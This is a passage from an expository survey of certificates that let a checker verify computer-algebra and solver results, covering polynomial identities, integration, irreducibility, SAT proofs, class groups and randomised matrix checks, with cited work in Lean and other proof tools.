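Suppose M were a sum of squares of polynomials h₁, h₂ and so on. M has degree 6, so each h has degree at most 3. No h can contain an x³ term, because the squares would then add up to a polynomial with a positive x⁶ coefficient, and M has no x⁶ term. The same argument rules out y³, then x² and y², and then x and y. That leaves only a constant and multiples of xy, x²y and xy². In the square of such a polynomial, x²y² comes only from squaring the xy term, so its coefficient in the sum can't be negative. But in M it is −3, so M is not a sum of squares of polynomials.

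A checker that accepts only sums of squares is therefore sound but not complete. Allowing a slightly more general certificate solves the problem for M:

(x²+y²)²·M = x²y²(x²+y²+1)(x²+y²−2)² + (x²−y²)².

Multiplying out the factor x²+y²+1 turns the right-hand side into a sum of squares. Dividing by (x²+y²)² then proves that M is nonnegative away from x = y = 0, where the divisor is zero but M equals 1. Artin proved in 1927 that every nonnegative polynomial has a certificate of this kind, with a suitable multiplier on the left, although the polynomials in it can be very large.

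### Antiderivatives

An antiderivative of f is a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation follows fixed rules, so a program can check F by differentiating it and needs no separate certificate. For example, x·ln x − x is an antiderivative of ln x because its derivative is ln x + x·(1/x) − 1, which equals ln x.

The last step, confirming that two formulas are equal, is not always easy. With polynomials, one can expand both sides and compare coefficients. But Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether a formula is zero everywhere if the formula may contain sines, exponentials and absolute values along with ordinary arithmetic and the constants π and ln 2. A sound checker for antiderivatives must therefore sometimes reject a correct answer.

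A matching derivative also doesn't guarantee a correct definite integral. Take the integral of 1/(2 + cos x) from 0 to 2π. A standard substitution gives the antiderivative

F(x) = (2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3),

and its derivative is indeed 1/(2 + cos x) wherever F is defined. Subtracting the values at the two ends gives F(2π) − F(0) = 0. This can't be right, because the integrand always lies between 1/3 and 1. The correct value is 2π/√3, or about 3.63.

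The error comes from a jump in F at x = π. Infinitely many angles have the same tangent, and the arctangent returns the one between −π/2 and π/2. As x passes π, tan(x/2) goes from very large positive values to very large negative ones, so the arctangent jumps from one end of its range to the other. F then drops by 2π/√3, the amount missing from the answer. A branch cut is a place where a function such as the arctangent or the logarithm switches between its possible values.

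Differentiating an antiderivative F can't detect a jump in it. Davenport points out that a step function, which is 0 up to some point and 1 after it, has derivative 0, so the algebraic theory behind symbolic integration programs treats it as a constant. To certify a definite integral, the checker must also confirm that F has no jumps between the limits. This can be much harder than differentiating, as the Mathematica developers found when they tried to locate jumps automatically.

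### Using outside algebra systems from Lean

In Lean, people usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands that construct the detailed steps for the kernel to check. A tactic can send part of the work to a computer algebra system and build a proof from the result. Guo and colleagues give the example of polyrith, which gets the multipliers for an ideal membership problem from SageMath and verifies the resulting identity in Lean.

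*Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to Gröbner bases. Its tactics translate the polynomials into a script for SageMath or SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and translate the output back into Lean. Lean's standard representation of polynomials suits general proofs but not calculation, so the tactics use a separate one to check the identities.

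To check a Gröbner basis, Lean has to verify two things. It first applies Buchberger's criterion, which Guo and colleagues had proved in Lean. This requires a fixed order for the terms of a polynomial. In lexicographic order, for example, higher powers of x come first, then higher powers of y, and so on. For each pair of polynomials in the basis, one multiplies both so that their leading terms match, then subtracts. The difference must leave remainder 0 on division by the basis. In the earlier example, let g₁ = x + y + z and g₂ = y² + yz + z². Their leading terms are x and y², and the test for this pair is

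y²·g₁ − x·g₂ = −(yz + z²)·g₁ + (y + z)·g₂.

SageMath or SymPy computes the multipliers on the right-hand side of the identity. Lean then expands the identity and checks that the degrees of the products are within the limits for a valid division.

Lean also has to confirm that the basis and the original polynomials generate the same ideal, because a basis can pass this test even if they don't. The single polynomial x, for instance, always passes because there are no pairs to test. Lean checks that each basis polynomial is a combination of the originals, like z³ − 1 above, and that each original is a combination of the basis polynomials. Once Lean has verified the basis, a nonzero remainder proves that a polynomial is not in the ideal.

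Shen and colleagues limit their tactics to polynomials with rational coefficients and lexicographic order. They demonstrate the tactics on small examples and give no timings, so their paper doesn't show how well the approach works for large bases.

*DSLean* (Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) connects Lean to another algebra system, Macaulay2, and covers more kinds of coefficients, including complex numbers and finite fields. It also provides a tactic for differential equations that uses SageMath. SageMath returns a formula for the solutions with no further evidence, and Lean's library doesn't yet contain much of the theory of differential equations, so the tactic has to add SageMath's correctness as an axiom. It displays a notice to the user when it does this.

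One of their examples shows why the formula alone isn't enough. For the equation x·y′ + y = 0, they give the general solution y = C/x, where C is an arbitrary constant. Substituting C/x into the equation confirms that it is a solution, but the tactic's output is supposed to cover all solutions, which substitution can't establish. A function that equals 1/x for positive x and 2/x for negative x also satisfies the equation everywhere except at 0, and no single C fits it.

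### Large certificates

*Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) applies ideal membership to a much larger problem, checking hardware circuits that multiply two 64-bit numbers. A polynomial describes each logic gate. For example, an AND gate with inputs a and b and output g gives ab − g, which is zero when the gate works correctly. Another polynomial is the output number minus the product of the two input numbers. The circuit multiplies correctly if this polynomial belongs to the ideal generated by the gate polynomials and the polynomials x² − x, which restrict each variable x to 0 or 1.

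(The calculation is done modulo 2¹²⁸, which loses nothing because both the output and the product are smaller than that.)

Algebra alone is too slow for some circuit designs, so Kaufmann and Saccomani combine it with a solver for logical formulas, whose results Lean also checks. They tested two programs on 192 designs, and Lean accepted both programs' certificates for every design, in less than seven minutes each. Their first attempt, which turned each step of a certificate into a separate Lean theorem, took 80 seconds for an 8-bit circuit. They now use a compiled checker that they have proved correct in Lean.

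The new system also closes a gap in earlier checkers, which received the gate polynomials from the same untrusted program that produced the certificate. If that program had misread the circuit, the certificate could be valid but apply to a different circuit. Lean now reads the circuit file directly.

With one of the two programs, AMulet2, checking a certificate took between 2 and 31 times as long as producing it, with a median of 13. With the other, TalisMan2, checking and producing a certificate took about the same time. So these certificates make the results more reliable but don't save time.

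Certificates can also become too large to be practical. Kaufmann and Saccomani mention another tool whose certificates for 64-bit multipliers take up as much as 365 gigabytes. Gokavarapu, Isukapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Succinct Strict Pair Certificates for Reduced Gröbner Bases*, study how much shorter a certificate becomes if it can reuse intermediate results. One of their examples is the Gröbner basis consisting of g = xy − y and h = xᴰ⁺¹ − 1, where D = 2ᵏ. Buchberger's criterion requires a single identity:

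y·h − xᴰ·g = (1 + x + x² + … + xᴰ⁻¹)·g.

The multiplier on the right is the only one that meets the criterion's conditions. When written out in full, it has D terms, which is more than a million for k = 20.

The shorter certificate builds the same product by repeated doubling. It starts with P₀ = g = y(x − 1). Adding x·P₀ gives P₁ = y(x² − 1), adding x²·P₁ gives P₂ = y(x⁴ − 1), and after k additions the result is y(xᴰ − 1), which equals the left-hand side. Every intermediate polynomial has two terms, so each step is easy to check. In Gokavarapu and colleagues' format, the certificate takes at most 33 + 76k bits, or 1,553 bits for k = 20.

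A shorter certificate isn't always quicker to check. In a separate test of a Python prototype that recorded individual polynomial divisions, verification took longer than generation on every group of problems. For the largest group, verification took 31 seconds, while the fastest generation method took about 6. The verifier was deliberately simple and repeated searches whose results the generator had saved.

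Reusing intermediate results can also make expansion impossible. Starting from x − 1, add x² times the current polynomial, then x⁴ times the new one, then x⁸ times the next, and so on. The number of terms doubles each time, so a certificate with a few dozen steps can describe a polynomial too long for any computer to write out. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove that a checker that makes random choices can still verify such certificates efficiently, with a small probability of error. No one knows whether an efficient check exists without random choices.

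## Proving that no answer exists

A checker can test a program's factorisation by multiplying, its antiderivative by differentiating, and its solution by substituting. Sometimes, though, the program reports that a polynomial has no factors, that no formula can express a function's antiderivative, or that a list of conditions contradicts itself. The checker then has to verify a claim about every possible candidate, and there may be infinitely many, rather than test a single answer.

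Some negative answers have short certificates, such as the identity showing that xy = 1 and x = 0 contradict each other, or Kuratowski's patterns for non-planar graphs. In both cases, a theorem guarantees that if a certain object exists, no candidate can work, so the checker only has to examine that object. Other kinds of negative answer need their own theorems, and their certificates can be very large.

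### Polynomials that don't factor

An integer polynomial whose coefficients have no common divisor is irreducible if it isn't the product of two integer polynomials of lower degree. A factoring program splits a polynomial into factors and reports that each one is irreducible. In *Towards Verified Polynomial Factorisation*, Davenport (2024) observes that the product is easy to check but irreducibility is much harder. He describes several certificates of irreducibility, built mostly from data that factoring programs already compute.

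All of them use arithmetic modulo a prime p, which replaces each coefficient by its remainder on division by p. If f = g·h over the integers, the same equation holds modulo p, and g and h keep their degrees as long as p doesn't divide the leading coefficient of f. So if f is irreducible modulo such a p, it is irreducible over the integers. The simplest certificate is a single prime. The prime 2 works for x² + x + 1 because substituting 0 or 1 gives 1 modulo 2, so the polynomial has no root there and no linear factor.

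For a typical polynomial of degree n, only about one prime in n works, and for some polynomials none does. Abbott (2020), in *Certifying Irreducibility in Z[x]*, gives the example x⁴ + x³ + 3x + 4, which factors modulo every prime. But the factorisations for different primes can contradict each other:

modulo 2: x·(x³ + x² + 1)
modulo 5: (x² + 3x + 3)²

Each factor shown is irreducible modulo its prime. The first factorisation implies that a proper factor over the integers would have degree 1 or 3, and the second implies that it would have degree 2. No degree satisfies both, so the polynomial is irreducible over the integers. The certificate is the list of primes with their factorisations.

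This method fails for x⁴ + 1. Modulo 2 the polynomial is (x + 1)⁴. Modulo an odd prime, the product of two non-squares is always a square, so at least one of −1, 2 and −2 must be a square s². Each case gives a factorisation:

if s² = −1: x⁴ + 1 = (x² + s)(x² − s)
if s² = 2: x⁴ + 1 = (x² + sx + 1)(x² − sx + 1)
if s² = −2: x⁴ + 1 = (x² + sx − 1)(x² − sx − 1)

There are always two quadratic factors, which may split further, so comparing degrees can never rule out a quadratic factor over the integers.

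Davenport's remaining basic certificate uses one prime and a bound on coefficient size. For x⁴ + 1, the prime 5 is enough. Modulo 5, x⁴ + 1 equals x⁴ − 4, which factors as (x² + 2)(x² − 2). The squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4, so neither 2 nor −2 is a square and both factors are irreducible. This already excludes linear factors over the integers.

Suppose x² + ax + b, with a and b integers, were a factor of x⁴ + 1. The four complex roots of x⁴ + 1 all have absolute value 1. Since b is the product of two of these roots and −a is their sum, |b| ≤ 1 and |a| ≤ 2. The integers from −2 to 2 all have different remainders modulo 5, so the remainders of a and b determine their values. The only candidates are therefore x² + 2 and x² − 2. But x⁴ + 1 = (x² + 2)(x² − 2) + 5, so dividing by either one leaves a remainder of 5. Hence x⁴ + 1 is irreducible.

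When the coefficients could be larger, the prover has to extend the factorisation from p to a higher power pⁿ. The code for this is notoriously hard to write, but the checker can verify the result by multiplying the factors. The checker must also confirm that no combination of the factors gives a true factor, which means ruling out 2ʳ − 2 combinations for r factors. The worst case is the Swinnerton-Dyer polynomials, whose roots are sums of square roots such as √2 + √3. One of degree 64 has at least 32 factors modulo every prime, which gives at least four billion combinations. Davenport and his collaborators found that FLINT, a library for number theory, can reduce the work by using the degrees of the factors modulo several primes to exclude most combinations. Other modern programs avoid the search by using lattice reduction. If such a program reports that a polynomial is irreducible, Davenport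 knows of no easy way to prove it.

These certificates also rely on factors being irreducible modulo p, which is another negative claim. Baanen, Chavarri Villarello and Dahmen (2024), in *Certifying Rings of Integers in Number Fields*, certify it with a test due to Rabin. For x² + 2 modulo 5, the test has two parts: x² + 2 must divide x²⁵ − x and have no factor in common with x⁵ − x. The checker replaces x² by −2 wherever it appears. Then x⁵ = x·(−2)² = 4x = −x, and raising this to the fifth power gives x²⁵ = x, which settles the first part. For the second, x⁵ − x becomes −2x, or 3x modulo 5, and the prover supplies the multipliers 3 and 4x:

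3·(x² + 2) + 4x·3x = 15x² + 6 = 1 modulo 5.

Any common factor would have to divide 1. The certificate for a negative claim has again become an identity to expand.

### Certificates from prime values, and who produces them

Abbott proposes a different kind of certificate. At x = 4, the polynomial x⁴ + 1 has the value 257, which is prime. If the polynomial were a product g·h of nonconstant polynomials with integer coefficients, then g(4)·h(4) would be 257, so g(4) or h(4) would be 1 or −1. But every root of x⁴ + 1 has absolute value 1 and so lies at least 3 away from 4. The absolute value of g(4) is the product of the distances from 4 to the roots of g, so it is at least 3, and the same holds for h(4). This is a contradiction, so the number 4 and a proof that 257 is prime certify that x⁴ + 1 is irreducible.

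Abbott's main improvement is to allow the polynomial's value to be a prime times a small factor. The polynomial x¹² + 12x⁴ + 92 first takes a prime value at x = 2865, and that prime has 42 digits. At x = 5, its value is 3 × 81,382,739, where 81,382,739 is prime and 3 is small enough for a similar argument to work.

Davenport wrote in 2024 that he knew of no factoring program that gives any evidence of irreducibility. He was describing the programs people ordinarily use, and prototypes that give such evidence already existed. Abbott had built one in the algebra system CoCoA, and Kirkels had used another system, Magma, to implement an algorithm that assigns a certificate to every irreducible polynomial. The factoring program *Berlekamp Zassenhaus* had also been developed together with a complete proof of its correctness in the proof assistant Isabelle, and it factors polynomials of degree 100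 within seconds.

Baanen and colleagues have since made certificates much more usable. Their SageMath script picks between comparing degrees and finding a large prime value, then writes a proof for Lean to check. They needed this to verify entries in a large online database of number theory. The checks modulo p usually run automatically up to about degree 12, but above that they can exceed Lean's limits on time and recursion. Davenport's project, also in Lean, was still stuck on the general bound for coefficients in September 2024. The standard proof, from 1974, expands one expression, with a remark that another gives the same sum. Only the totals match, not the individual terms, and Davenport reports in his slides on the project that sorting this out took days.

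Producing a certificate can take longer than finding the answer. On most of Abbott's examples, the prototype needed a quarter to half a second, while CoCoA's ordinary factoring program took under a hundredth of a second. But on a Swinnerton-Dyer polynomial of degree 64, the prototype produced a certificate in about 20 seconds, while the ordinary program needed about 300 seconds to recognise that the polynomial was irreducible. That certificate used a 181-digit prime, which Abbott had tested only with a method that can very occasionally accept a composite number.

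### Functions without an elementary antiderivative

A function is elementary if you can build it from x and constants using arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and roots of polynomial equations. The function e^(−x²) has an antiderivative, which statisticians use routinely, but it has no elementary one. Searching through formulas could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

Liouville's principle, which dates from 1835, drastically limits the formulas that one has to consider. Let K be the collection of functions obtained by arithmetic from x, constants and whatever exponentials, logarithms and roots appear in f. K must also contain the derivatives of all its members. If f has an elementary antiderivative, then

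f = v₀′ + c₁·v₁′/v₁ + … + cₙ·vₙ′/vₙ,

where the c's are constants, v₀ is in K, and the other v's are in K too, except that they may contain some additional constants. *Generalization of Risch's Algorithm to Special Functions* (2013) gives the exact statement. The antiderivative is then v₀ + c₁·ln v₁ + … + cₙ·ln vₙ, so integrating f never requires any new functions except logarithms. Davenport compares the original search to looking for a needle in a haystack, and says the principle leaves "only a single bale of hay".

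For a product f·e^g, where f and g are fractions of polynomials and g isn't constant, the principle has a simple consequence, which *Differential Galois Theory and non-Integrability of Planar Polynomial Vector Fields* (2017) uses. The antiderivative is elementary exactly when some fraction of polynomials h satisfies

h′ + g′·h = f,

and in that case it is h·e^g. For e^(−x²) the equation is h′ − 2xh = 1. Suppose that h had a denominator that was zero at some point. Differentiating raises the power in the denominator by one, so h′ would grow faster near that point than 2xh does, and the two could not cancel to leave 1. Hence h is a polynomial. If h has degree d, then 2xh has degree d + 1, which is higher than the degree of h′, so the left side has degree at least 1 and can't equal 1. The only case left is h = 0, which gives 0 = 1. So there is no elementary antiderivative. For x·e^(−x²), by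 contrast, the equation is h′ − 2xh = x, and h = −1/2 solves it.

Risch's algorithm, from 1969, extends such comparisons to nested exponentials and logarithms, handling one layer at a time. Davenport says that a certificate of "no elementary integral" would need a formal proof of Liouville's principle, written once, and a record of every comparison in a form that a proof assistant can read. He has done neither, though he once had a program that printed informal proofs of this kind. A certificate has to justify only the cases that come up in one integral, whereas a proof that the algorithm is correct must also show that its many cases cover everything. Risch dealt with one case by saying that it was similar to another, but the similarity was not exact, and Davenport published a correction in 1986.

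To check a proof that an integrand has no elementary antiderivative, the checker must be able to recognise when a constant is zero. *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives the integrand (e^(e^r) + e^s + t)·e^(x²), where r, s and t are rational numbers. It has an elementary antiderivative only if the constant in brackets is zero, and it isn't clear that any algorithm can always decide whether it is. For a wider class of integrands, no algorithm can decide whether an elementary antiderivative exists. Some correct answers in that class therefore have no certificate, because if they all did, a program could settle every case by trying all possible certificates in turn.

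Roots in the integrand make the problem harder in another way. Liouville proved in 1833 that 1/√(1 + x⁴) has no elementary antiderivative, but a general method has to find the functions v₁, v₂ and so on that go inside the logarithms. The integrand determines where each function must be zero or infinite, and the relative orders of those zeros and infinities. There may be no function with exactly those orders, but there may be one when they are all multiplied by some whole number N. A program can try N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but if no N works, it will never stop unless it has an upper limit on N.

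For some integrands such a limit exists. If the root is the square root of a cubic polynomial with rational coefficients and no repeated roots, the problem concerns an elliptic curve. When the pattern is also rational, a theorem Mazur published in 1977 implies that the smallest suitable N is at most 12. The certificate would then consist of the failed attempts and Mazur's theorem, which Davenport calls "fairly deep" but thinks a specialist might be able to prove with a proof assistant. In general no practical certificate is known, and he suspects there may be integrals for which a program can't prove its negative answer.

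*Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions II* (Blake, 2026) makes some progress on integrands with a single root, such as ln(x + √(x² + 1)). The method guesses the general form of the antiderivative and solves linear equations for the coefficients. Until now, a failure didn't prove that no answer exists, because the guess might have been too narrow. Blake shows that failure is conclusive when theorems guarantee that the guess was wide enough, or when a logarithm would need a coefficient that isn't constant. A simple example of the second case, without roots, is 1/ln x. The only logarithm that could appear in its antiderivative is ln(ln x), whose derivative is 1/(x·ln x), so the coefficient would have to be x.

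The algorithm assumes that it has correctly identified which expressions are constants. Blake points out that a mistake here could make it wrongly report that no elementary integral exists, but never return a wrong integral, because it checks every integral by differentiation before returning it. A sequel, *Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions III* (2026), allows answers that contain special functions, which are named functions that aren't elementary. Such an answer is easy to check by differentiation, but the user may also want to know whether the special function was necessary. The program can certify that it was for 22 of the 24 answers in the paper's examples. In strict mode, it labels an answer without this guarantee as found but not certified.

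### Formulas that nothing satisfies

The most developed certificates for negative answers come from logic. A Boolean formula contains variables that are either true or false, and is usually written as a list of clauses, each giving alternatives of which at least one must hold. Programs called SAT solvers look for values that satisfy every clause, or report that none exist, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. Engineers rely on these programs to verify control systems for trains and aircraft, where an unsatisfiable formula can mean that no dangerous state is possible.

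A solver can justify this answer by proof logging: while it searches, it writes each new clause that it deduces to a file. The standard format is called DRAT. As an example, take these four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The solver writes a proof with two lines. The first is the clause "a". To test it, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, so the assumption was wrong and the checker adds "a" to the list. The second line is the empty clause, which contains no alternatives and so can never be true. Since a is now true, clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. The checker therefore accepts the empty clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

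Real proofs can have billions of lines, but most lines need only this kind of check. The checker never has to guess, because it only follows values that earlier clauses force. DRAT permits two other kinds of step. The solver may delete clauses it no longer needs, which keeps the checker's list short and can't create a contradiction. It may also add certain clauses that don't follow from the others but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For instance, if x is a new variable, the solver may add "x or not a", because setting x to true always satisfies it. Such clauses let the solver introduce abbreviations, which can make a proof much shorter.

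The DRAT format is simple enough that people have proved some of its checkers correct. *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning* (Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, 2025), the record of a June 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, calls SAT proof logging perhaps the most successful example of certifying algorithms for hard problems. Proof logging catches errors caused by faulty hardware or a faulty compiler as well as those in the solver. Developers can also use a log to find an invalid step even when the final answer happens to be right.

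### How large the proofs become

The best-known huge proof is about colouring the whole numbers from 1 to n so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. With two colours, n can't exceed 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

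In *Schur number five* (2018), Marijn Heule proved that the limit with five colours is 160. Listing the colour of each number from 1 to 160 is enough to show that 160 is possible, and takes only a few lines. Showing that 161 is impossible took a proof that Davenport puts at two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. A file that large is hard to store or send, but interactive methods can sometimes replace a long proof with a short exchange of questions and answers.

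A better format could shorten many proofs, but probably not all of them. If every unsatisfiable formula had a certificate that was short compared with the formula and quick to check, the problem classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most experts doubt. Cao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducibility Testing of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard*, translate any formula of a standard type into a polynomial that is irreducible exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Short certificates of irreducibility for all such polynomials would therefore give short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas, so polynomials face the same obstacle.

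The result concerns sparse polynomials, for which a program stores only the nonzero terms. The polynomial x^1000003 − 1 takes up two entries, but one of its irreducible factors has 1,000,003 terms. The obstacle doesn't arise if the input lists every coefficient, including the zeros, because known algorithms can then factor the polynomial in a reasonable time.

### Optimisation and other solvers

Optimisation software looks for the best solution, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Its answer includes both a schedule and the claim that no cheaper one exists. Bjørner and colleagues write that even the best solvers sometimes return solutions that violate the constraints, or wrongly claim that a solution is the best possible.

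DRAT isn't well suited to these problems because its clauses can't easily express arithmetic. One remedy is to log inequalities between variables that are 0 or 1. For example, a solver might have to prove that three letters can't go into two boxes with at most one letter in each. Each variable stands for one letter and one box, and is 1 if that letter goes in that box. Each letter needs a box, which gives three inequalities that together make the sum of all the variables at least 3. Each box holds at most one letter, which gives two inequalities that together make the same sum at most 2. Adding up all five gives 3 ≤ 2, which is a contradiction. A solver working with clauses would have to consider the possible placements separately, unless it introduced abbreviations.

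Koops reported at the seminar that logging and checking such inequality proofs is now nearly as fast as for SAT. In an earlier approach, solvers wrote out high-level reasons for their conclusions, but this was less successful because simple checkers couldn't verify the reasons efficiently. Solvers that mix whole numbers and fractions have a further problem, because they normally use rounded arithmetic and accept small violations. Gleixner reported that SCIP 10, one such solver, has an exact mode that can log a proof for most of its techniques.

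A solver can produce certificates and still be competitive. In 2024, one track of the annual competition for programs that check hardware designs required every entrant to produce certificates, and Biere reported that its winner outperformed the previous best programs.

Progress is slower for solvers that combine logic with several theories, such as arithmetic and data structures. According to Bjørner and colleagues, these solvers' proof formats have so many rules that it is hard to tell whether the rules are consistent. For polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, Ábrahám told the seminar that a solution still seemed "completely out of reach".

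Proving that no solution exists is difficult when there are several variables. With one variable, a prover can cover the number line with intervals and name a condition that fails throughout each one. For example, x² < 1 and x > 2 can't both hold, because the first fails for x ≥ 1, the second fails for x ≤ 2, and these two intervals cover the line. With more variables, each interval needs its own covering in the next variable, and so on. Davenport describes work on checking these nested coverings, but it was unfinished as of 2024.

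### Answers that depend on a hypothesis

Some programs return negative answers that are correct only if a mathematical hypothesis is true. An important case is the class group, which measures how far a number system departs from unique factorisation. In the system of numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2·3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. The class group of this system has two elements, rather than the one it would have if factorisation were unique.

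To compute a class group, a program starts with a list of primes of the number system and looks for relations between them. The answer is right only if no prime outside the list would contribute anything new, which is another negative claim. Minkowski proved that listing the primes up to a certain limit is enough. His limit grows roughly with the square root of |D|, where D, the discriminant, is a whole number attached to the system. In 1990 Bach proved that a limit of 12·(ln |D|)² is enough if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. For a system like the one above but with a D of about −10⁴⁰, Minkowski's limit is around 6·10¹⁹, which makes the list too long to use, while Bach's is around 100,000, which is practical.

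PARI/GP, a widely used program for number theory, computes class groups assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A separate command, bnfcertify, tries to confirm the result without that assumption, but it has to deal with all the primes up to a much larger limit and can take far longer than the original computation. A proof of the generalised hypothesis would make all the earlier answers unconditional without anyone having to rerun the program. A proof of the ordinary Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be enough, because it concerns only one of the family of functions that the generalised hypothesis covers.

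Abbott's certificates for irreducible polynomials also involve an unproved statement, but it affects only whether the search always finds a certificate, whereas the assumption about class groups affects whether the answer is correct. Bunyakovsky conjectured in the nineteenth century that irreducible polynomials take prime values infinitely often, after dividing by any factor common to all their values. This would guarantee that a suitable large prime exists for every irreducible polynomial. If the conjecture is false, the search may fail for some polynomials, but any certificate it finds is still valid.

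A proof assistant can make such conditions explicit. Cao and colleagues checked their results on sparse polynomials in Lean. The proof that the problem is hard needs no extra assumptions. A second theorem, which limits how hard the problem can be, relies on a fast test for primes and an estimate of how many primes certain number systems contain. The project didn't formalise these published results, so the Lean version lists them as hypotheses.

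## Fast randomised checks for large computations

Heule's proof about five colours fills two petabytes, and some of Kaufmann and Saccomani's circuit certificates take far longer to check than to produce. A checker can often do much less work by making random choices, with a tiny, known probability of error. It uses these choices to reduce a large claim to a small one that is almost always false if the large one is false.

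### Multiplying by a random vector

Multiplying two n×n matrices A and B by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check whether a matrix C equals AB. The checker picks a vector v of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. Computing each of Bv, A(Bv) and Cv takes n² multiplications. For n = 2,048, the check takes about 13 million multiplications, compared with 8.6 billion for the full product.

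For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With v = (1, 1), Bv is (11, 15) and A(Bv) is (41, 93), but Cv is (41, 94), so the checker rejects C. With v = (1, 0), A(Bv) and Cv are both (19, 43), and the check misses the error because the zero in v multiplies the column that contains the error. Two of the four vectors with entries 0 or 1 expose the error.

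If C is not equal to AB, at least half of the 0/1 vectors v reveal the error, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D = AB − C, which then has a nonzero entry d in some column j. If every entry of v except vⱼ is fixed, the entry of Dv in the same row as d is a fixed number plus d·vⱼ. Its values for vⱼ = 0 and vⱼ = 1 differ by d, so at most one of them is zero. The checker therefore accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/2 in one trial, and with probability below one in a trillion after 40 independent trials. It never rejects a correct C.

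Choosing the entries of v from a larger set S reduces the error probability to at most 1/|S| per trial, by the same argument. Dumas (2018), in *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud*, describes a variant that needs only one random number r and uses the vector (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹). A wrong row of C then gives a nonzero polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1. This polynomial has at most n − 1 roots, so the error probability is at most (n − 1)/|S|.

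The check also works for longer algorithms built from matrix products. The prover sends every intermediate product, and the checker follows the same algorithm but tests each product instead of computing it.

Such checks are most valuable in the middle of very long computations. In *Certification of Minimal Approximant Bases*, Giorgi and Neiger (2018) cite a record attack on a problem that underlies some encryption methods. One step took a year of processor time, and its output was used in a computation that took 355 processor-years. They designed a randomised check for the output of steps like this one, so that an error could be caught before the longer computation began.

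### Catching the wrong determinant

A random prime can play the same role as a random vector. To check Mathematica's wrong 14×14 determinants, the checker picks a random prime p between 2⁶² and 2⁶³. It replaces each of the 196 entries with its remainder modulo p and computes the determinant with these small numbers, which takes about a thousand multiplications. It then compares the result with Mathematica's answer modulo p.

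A wrong answer passes only if p divides the difference between it and the true determinant. For instance, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) has determinant 5. If a program returned 12, the difference would be 7, and the check would miss the error only if p were 7.

The checker can bound the number of bad primes without knowing the true determinant by using Hadamard's inequality, under which the absolute value of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the matrix's columns. For any matrix built by the trio's recipe, this product is below 10^9769, so the difference has fewer than 32,500 bits. Every 63-bit prime is larger than 2⁶², so at most 524 of them can divide such a number. There are roughly 10¹⁷ primes of this size, so the chance of picking a bad one is about 1 in 200 trillion.

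(Hadamard's inequality alone would probably have exposed these particular errors. For random entries like the trio's, the product of the column lengths is usually around 10^9766, and both of Mathematica's answers were hundreds of times larger. But the inequality can't catch a wrong answer of a plausible size.)

Demeyer and colleagues describe how to recover the determinant from its values modulo several primes, using Hadamard's bound to find how many primes are enough. Recovering it here would take more than 500 primes of this size, but checking an answer takes only one. The checker should use its own code for the calculation modulo p, because a program's two determinant routines may depend on each other, as SageMath's did in 2013. If the prover might be dishonest, the checker must also choose p after receiving the answer, because a prover that knew p beforehand could add any multiple of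 it to the true determinant without failing the check.

### Interactive certificates

For a matrix with a million rows, even a determinant modulo p takes too long to recompute, so the checker needs help from the prover. *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* (Dumas and Kaltofen, 2018) describes how to get this help through a short exchange of messages. The prover makes a claim, called the commitment. The checker replies with a random challenge, and the prover must send back a response that the checker can verify quickly.

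Suppose the prover claims that a square matrix A is non-singular, meaning that its determinant isn't zero. The checker sends a random vector b, and the prover must return a vector w with Aw = b. If A is non-singular, such a w always exists, and the checker can confirm it with a single matrix-vector multiplication. If A is singular, Aw = b has no solution for most vectors b. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second entry of Aw is always twice the first. If the checker picks both entries of b at random from 0 to 999, only 500 of the million possible vectors meet this condition. In general, a false claim survives with probability at most 1/|S|, where S is the set from which the checker picks the entries.

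The prover could instead send the inverse of A as an ordinary certificate, which the checker could test with Freivalds' method. But many large matrices are sparse (almost all their entries are zero), and their inverses usually aren't. With the interactive method, the checker only has to multiply by the sparse matrix itself.

Dumas and Kaltofen use this exchange as one half of a certificate for the rank of a matrix, which is the size of its largest non-singular block. To show that the rank is at least r, the prover names r rows and r columns and answers a challenge for the block where they meet. For the upper bound, the checker mixes the rows and columns at random. If the rank were higher than r, the block formed by the first r + 1 rows and columns would then almost certainly be non-singular. The prover shows that this block is singular by giving a nonzero vector that the block maps to zero.

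The checker multiplies by the matrix about twice in total. As an example of where this would help, Dumas gives a matrix with 1,911,130 rows. In 2007, a randomised program took 1,050 processor-days to find its rank, 1,033,568. *Linear Time Interactive Certificates for the Minimal Polynomial and the Determinant* (Dumas, Kaltofen and colleagues, 2018) provides a similar certificate for determinants.

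### Replacing the challenge with a hash

An interactive certificate convinces only the person who chose the challenges, because anyone else reading the messages cannot rule out that the two sides agreed on the challenges in advance. The checker must also be present while the prover works, which is impractical for a published result.

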